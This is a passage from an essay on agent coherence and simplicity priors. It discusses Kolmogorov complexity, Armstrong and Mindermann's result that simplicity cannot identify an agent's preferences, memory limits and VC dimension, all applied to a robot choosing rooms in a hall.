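Cueva also shows that counting a theory's ingredients is misleading. He compares two theories of risky choice with two adjustable numbers each. One transforms the value of money, and the other transforms the probabilities more flexibly. His criterion penalizes the first by 1.88 and the second by 5.12 (in natural logarithms). When he simulated data from the less flexible theory, criteria that count adjustable numbers identified it only 48% of the time, compared with 99% for his criterion. Counting bits of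 memory is misleading for the same reason, as in the example of the ten doors.

But the random list and the rooms still have the same penalty of one bit, because the formula depends only on how many policies each allows. Kolmogorov complexity does distinguish them. It is the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs a description of an object. "Always A" has a short program however many doors there are, but a typical random list has no program much shorter than the list.

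A limit on this length excludes almost all policies, whatever the programming language. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than k bits, so at most that many programs. Allowing only programs shorter than 1,000 bits keeps fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies for ten visits.

Which policies we keep depends on the language. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the complexities of x in two languages, and let P be a program in the first language that interprets the second. If we put P in front of the shortest program for x in the second language, we get a program for x in the first, so

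K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + length(P).

An object's complexity in a programming language is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Because an interpreter lets each of two languages run programs written in the other, an object's complexities in the two differ by at most a constant c, the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on the object. If x is more complex than y by over 2c bits in one language, it is also more complex in the other. A smaller difference may be reversed in the other language, and c can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen.

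In the hall, the two rules are close in complexity, and which is simpler can depend on the robot's commands. Suppose room A is directly opposite the front door and room B directly opposite the side door. If a robot navigates by a map and has the commands "go to A" and "go to B", "always go to A" is the simpler rule, and the hall agent's rule needs a condition about the door. If a robot instead has the commands "straight on" and "turn", the hall agent's rule is just "straight on", and "always go to A" needs the condition. Both robots are easy to build, and translating between their commands takes only a few words.

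### A goal as a code

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), written before he and Lorell proved their theorem, Wentworth describes optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state under a particular encoding. He shows that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

For finitely many outcomes, the equivalence takes two lines. Given a utility function u, assign each outcome x the probability

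Q(x) = 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾/Z,

where Z is the sum of 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ over all outcomes. An efficient code for Q uses −log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits for x, so every extra unit of utility saves one bit.

The hall agent gets 3 for front-A and side-B and 0 for the other two outcomes, so Z is 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 18. Its preferred outcomes take log₂(18/8) ≈ 1.17 bits to describe and the others take log₂ 18 ≈ 4.17, so going to the right room saves three bits. An agent that always wants room A has a different code, with short messages for front-A and side-A. Both agents make the world easier to describe in their own codes, and each code contains the same information as the agent's utility function. The claim that capable agents compress the world therefore rules out nothing until someone restricts the codes.

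In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a critic argued that everything is an optimizer relative to some encoding, and that an AI is frightening because its encoding is close to ours. Another participant replied with the invariance theorem. The theorem's constant can in principle be enormous, but no physical system can implement an encoding whose interpreter is too long. The participant expected virtually all the encodings that can be implemented to agree about which goals are natural. A moral rule, rewritten as a goal over histories of the universe, would probably take about 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ bits. An encoding that made it short would need an interpreter of about that length, so nobody could build it.

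The critic replied that two encodings with quite short interpreters can still give very different weights to the same goals. The critic also doubted that physical systems always have short descriptions as computer programs. An oddly chosen physical system, such as a rock drifting through space, might already count as the optimizer of a garbled goal over histories. An encoding very far from ours wouldn't rule out such a rock. The critic was willing to accept the argument if "virtually identical" was loose enough to cover such cases, but thought it would then give no reason to worry about an AI.

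The inference about interpreters is sound. If a goal takes a million bits in one language and ten in another, the interpreter must take at least 999,990. But the estimate for moral rules is far too high. It is right for a table that gives every possible history its own score, whereas the rule "score 1 if the agent never lies, and 0 otherwise" takes hardly more bits than a definition of lying. The longer description is needed only if the language cannot refer to the past, as in Byrnes's condition on air molecules. A limit on complexity thus permits many of the preferences over histories that the participant wanted to exclude. Which goal is simpler also depends on which robot's encoding is used, although both encodings are physically realizable.

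More generally, limiting the complexity of utility functions over histories excludes complicated behaviour but not simple, aimless behaviour, such as twitching once a second. Shah's construction turns any policy into a utility function over trajectories by adding a short instruction to reward whatever the policy does, so a policy with a short program always has a utility function with a short program.

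### Simplicity and the agent's preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to identify what an agent wants, even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every state. The state may contain the whole history. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains the agent's biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

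The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes, and its planner looks only at the immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for each of those actions, and its planner picks the worst one available.

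The proof starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward that explains the behaviour. Applying that planner to that reward yields the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. Each absurd explanation is the policy plus a short wrapper, so it can't be much more complex than the pair either. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour the same and hardly changes the complexity. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

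The hall agent may plan well and want room A after entering by the front door and room B after entering by the side door. Or it may always want room A but lose its way when it enters by the side door. If the state records only that the agent is in the hall, its preference is memoryless under the second explanation but not the first. Neither explanation is much simpler, and both predict the same visits today. But they predict different behavior if the agent gets better at finding its way, which matters for a claim about what happens as machines become more capable.

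Assuming that the agent plans perfectly would help only a little. It rules out the lost agent but not the reward of 1 for each action, because a perfect planner would follow that reward too. To exclude that reward, we would have to specify again what rewards may depend on.

The result also depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a reward, have short programs. They acknowledge that the theorem fails in a language designed so that the program "0" produces the sensible explanation, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for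 wine. A full account of a person would have to include such effects. For a simple agent such as a thermostat, the sensible explanation may be as short as the absurd ones, in which case simplicity does not favour any of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider complexity measures that add running time to program length, which would count against absurd explanations that are slow to run. The second, for example, has to consult the policy once for every available action, but they find that a small change to the planner removes this delay. They conclude that observers have to add assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or roughly rational behaviour.

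Sometimes an agent's internal workings help show what it wants. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, so that he will like her, and be judging his chances by his confidence. If we could read the algorithm she follows, we could tell which, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

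### What memory costs

A limit on physical memory doesn't depend on a theorist's vocabulary in the way that program length does, because the amount of matter in a machine is not arbitrary. Program length varies with the choice of programming language, which may be. A counter that runs from −10 to 10 has 21 distinguishable settings whether it is made of gears or transistors.

Storing a history takes much less memory than storing an arbitrary policy over histories. After 300 visits, a list of doors takes 300 bits. A table with a separate choice of room for each possible history would need 2³⁰¹ − 2 entries, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store such a table, however its builders described the states.

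A limit on memory excludes arbitrary policies over long histories but leaves most of the preferences people mean when they talk about caring about the past. An agent that wants never to have lied needs only one bit of memory to track whether it has. Even an agent that wants to have used the front door a prime number of times needs only ten bits to count a thousand visits. An agent can also write things down, and then a limit on its own memory doesn't limit what its choices depend on.

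A penalty on memory use is a softer limit than a fixed maximum, since an agent might drop any distinction that isn't worth the memory. If the hall agent forgot which door it had used, it would get 1.5 on average instead of 3, so the bit is worth up to 1.5 per visit. Since erasing a bit takes so little energy, a capable agent has little reason to economize. Whether the bit is worth storing also depends on how much the agent cares about the door. The penalty can therefore help us identify which of an agent's weak preferences probably won't survive, but not which distinctions it ought to make.

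### What training can teach

Learning is harder than storage, and one measure of the difficulty is the *VC dimension*, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* mentions as a classic measure of restrictiveness. In the ten-door building, the VC dimension is the largest number of doors for which a theory allows every combination of rooms. It is 1 for utility over rooms, because any two doors must lead to the same room. It is 2 for room and colour, 5 for room and corridor, and 10 for room and door. It is also 10 for a single bit chosen afterwards, so the VC dimension avoids the mistake of counting only the memory.

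The VC dimension also shows how many examples an agent needs. Five are enough if the right room depends on the corridor and the agent knows this, but the agent needs all ten if the room depends on the door.

When histories are long, no training process could provide enough examples to teach an arbitrary policy. With 50 visits there are 2⁵¹ − 2 histories, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. A million training runs contain at most 50 million choices, which cover at most about one history in 45 million. In all the others, the agent's behavior depends on how it generalizes. Training is therefore very unlikely to produce an agent with a fixed, arbitrary preference over every history. This is a better reason not to expect such an agent than the coherence theorems provide.

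How an agent generalizes depends on its design, including the language in which it represents states, and we can test this. Suppose a designer trains both robots using only the front door and rewards them for reaching room A. The robot that navigates by a map may learn "go to A", and the one that steers by its heading may learn "straight on". If the designer then sends them in by the side door, the first goes to A and the second goes to B. If we take their choices to express what they want, and count "in the hall" as a single state, the first has learned a memoryless preference and the second has not. Both rules fit the training data equally well, and the robots differ because they represent the hall differently. An experimenter can discover this without deciding which representation is right, though she couldn't infer from the result what a third robot with different sensors would learn.
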